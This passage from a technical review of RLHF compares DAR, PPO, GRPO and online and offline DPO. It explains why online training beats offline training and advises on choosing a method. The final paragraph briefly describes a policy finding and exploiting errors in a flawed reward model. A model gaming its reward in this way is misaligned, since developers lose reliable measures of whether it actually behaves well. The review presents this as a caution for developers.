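He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, compared these methods with their own, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). He and colleagues argue that PPO's KL penalty and its clipping increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from the original model. DAR replaces them with one objective containing two reverse KL penalties:

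E[A(x, y)] − β [α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)]

Here A is the advantage, π₀ is the original model and π_t is the policy that generated the latest responses. The weight α divides the penalty between them. The same derivation that gives DPO's target policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp(A(x, y)/β)

DAR then fits the policy to π* by minimising the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). This requires an average over π*, which DAR estimates by weighting responses from π_t. Apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt, the weight is

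(π₀(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^α exp(A(x, y)/β)

Each DAR update is supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, with more weight on the better ones. DAR needs no preference pairs or value model.

He and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1, and they found that capping the weights at 20 worked best. In some tests, they used β = 0.05. At that value, if π₀ and π_t give a response the same probability, its weight reaches the cap when the response is only 0.15 standard deviations above average, and is just 0.05 when the response is equally far below. With these settings, DAR mostly imitates above-average responses.

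Over a long run, the second penalty also keeps the policy less close to the original model. If training converges, π*, π_t and π are the same, and the formula gives a policy proportional to π₀ exp(A/(αβ)). Ignoring the cap and the rescaling, an α of 0.1 has the same final target as ordinary RLHF with β ten times smaller. The policy approaches that target in small steps, which may explain why training is stable.

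In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B-Instruct labelled responses from Qwen2-7B, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models with the original. The table gives win rates.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
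| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 8 points on average and came within 2 points of GRPO. It also beat PPO, which is a more complicated algorithm.

DAR's lead over GRPO is 15 points on summaries but only 0.3 on harmlessness. It also led in a second experiment with a newer base model, labeller and judge, averaging 82.6% compared with 75.2% for GRPO. Its reported advantage in the trade-off between reward and KL is harder to assess, because the curves don't compare total drift from the original model. For DAR, He and colleagues plot the combined penalty, which at a small α mostly measures distance from the latest policy, and the other methods have no such term.

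### Why new responses help

The advantage of online training is puzzling because its reward model usually learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. Sampling new responses and scoring them with that model adds no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same solution under the ideal conditions that DPO's derivation assumes.

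They nevertheless found a gap in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both offline and online training. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the original pairs, and trained on the best and worst. The reference was whichever policy had generated the responses. Online training scored about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

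One explanation is that training on responses from the current policy is more useful because it corrects what the policy actually does. If so, DPO should improve as its data come from more recent versions of the policy, whatever the source of the labels. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment supports this well, since the same checker or reward model labelled both the old and new responses.

Tang and colleagues found that the order of the data matters too. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This hardly helped on most datasets, with chat the main exception, even though the offline policy trained on the same responses as the online one. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO. Training on pairs from the final online policy barely improved the starting model, even though those responses were much better.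 Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

A second explanation is that a separate reward model generalises better than DPO's implicit reward. If so, the reward model should judge new responses more accurately, and the gain from online training should depend on this accuracy. Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward on held-out pairs and better at picking the best of several new responses. But Tang and colleagues found little relation between how accurately offline policies ranked pairs and the quality of the responses they generated. The explanation also doesn't show why two models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently.

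Swamy and colleagues answer that checking a response is often easier than producing one. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1, and only "11" earns a reward of 1. A reward model only has to recognise "11". If the reference policy gives 0 and 1 equal probability and β = 1, the target policy must choose 1 as its first token 65% of the time and, after a 1, choose 1 again 73% of the time. The 65% figure depends on the rewards of every possible continuation. With hundreds of tokens and a large vocabulary, there are far too many continuations to list.

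On this account, the reward model first learns a simple rule from the pairs, and RL then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. DPO has to search a larger set of policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple rule. If this account is right, the gap should disappear when producing a response is as easy as checking it, or when there is enough preference data to determine the policy directly.

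Swamy and colleagues tested the first prediction in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training gained at most about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary, and online training gained nothing. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

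These results support the account but also fit the other two accounts. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so stored pairs cover them better. A reward model can't predict ROUGE-L for a new post without access to the human-written summary, so its scores would be a poor guide for any online method.

Another of their experiments suggests that part of the gap comes from old data. When all the original pairs came from the starting model, one round of online DPO from that model did no better than offline DPO, but a further round with responses from the DPO-trained policy improved the result. Old data is the cause with the most direct support. The ease of checking responses may explain why a reward model can label fresh ones well enough to be useful.

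Poor control of drift may also contribute to the gap between online and offline training, as Song and colleagues' coverage theory predicts. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole gap, because a gap remained even though their online and offline runs used the same form of penalty.

### DPO in current training recipes

In 2024, open models often seemed to use DPO while commercial models used online reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO, while Xu and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Claude as trained with PPO.

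This changed with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in 2025 that was trained with GRPO, an online RL method. Lanchantin and colleagues describe GRPO as widely used for models that reason at length before answering. Online RL suits mathematics and programming because a program can easily check any number of new answers.

Some developers still use DPO as a stage before RL. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and RL, and the TeleChat2 family was also trained with DPO. These examples are too few to show how common DPO is.

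A developer doesn't have to choose between RL on checkable tasks and preference training, and some evidence supports combining the two stages. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on checkable mathematics and open-ended chat together, scoring the mathematics with a checker and the chat with a reward model. This model did better at chat than one trained on chat alone.

### Which method to choose

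Offline DPO is the better starting point when a developer has good preference pairs, little computing power and no reliable way to score new responses. It works best if the pairs came from the starting model or a similar one. If a DPO model performs poorly, the developer should try better data before switching to PPO, because the dataset mattered much more than the choice of algorithm in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

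Iterated or semi-online DPO makes sense once a developer has a trustworthy reward model and can generate text between rounds. It provides much of the benefit of online training without a value model. One extra round also takes little compute and can test whether full online training is worthwhile. The developer samples responses from the DPO-trained policy, labels them with the reward model and trains again. If people don't prefer the new model to the old one, the reward model may be too weak for a longer run.

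The case for online RL is strongest when a program can check the answers and the developer has many prompts without labelled responses. The starting model must already answer correctly some of the time. If every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages in GRPO are zero and online DPO has no correct answer to use in a pair, so the model learns nothing from that prompt with either method. PPO also takes time and expertise to tune, and GRPO or online DPO is easier to run when memory is limited.

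A flawed reward model is a reason to be cautious with every online method, including online DPO, because the policy can find and exploit errors through new responses that were not apparent in the stored pairs. A short offline run may then be safer than a long online one. A developer who does train online needs fresh human judgements of the policy's responses during training.
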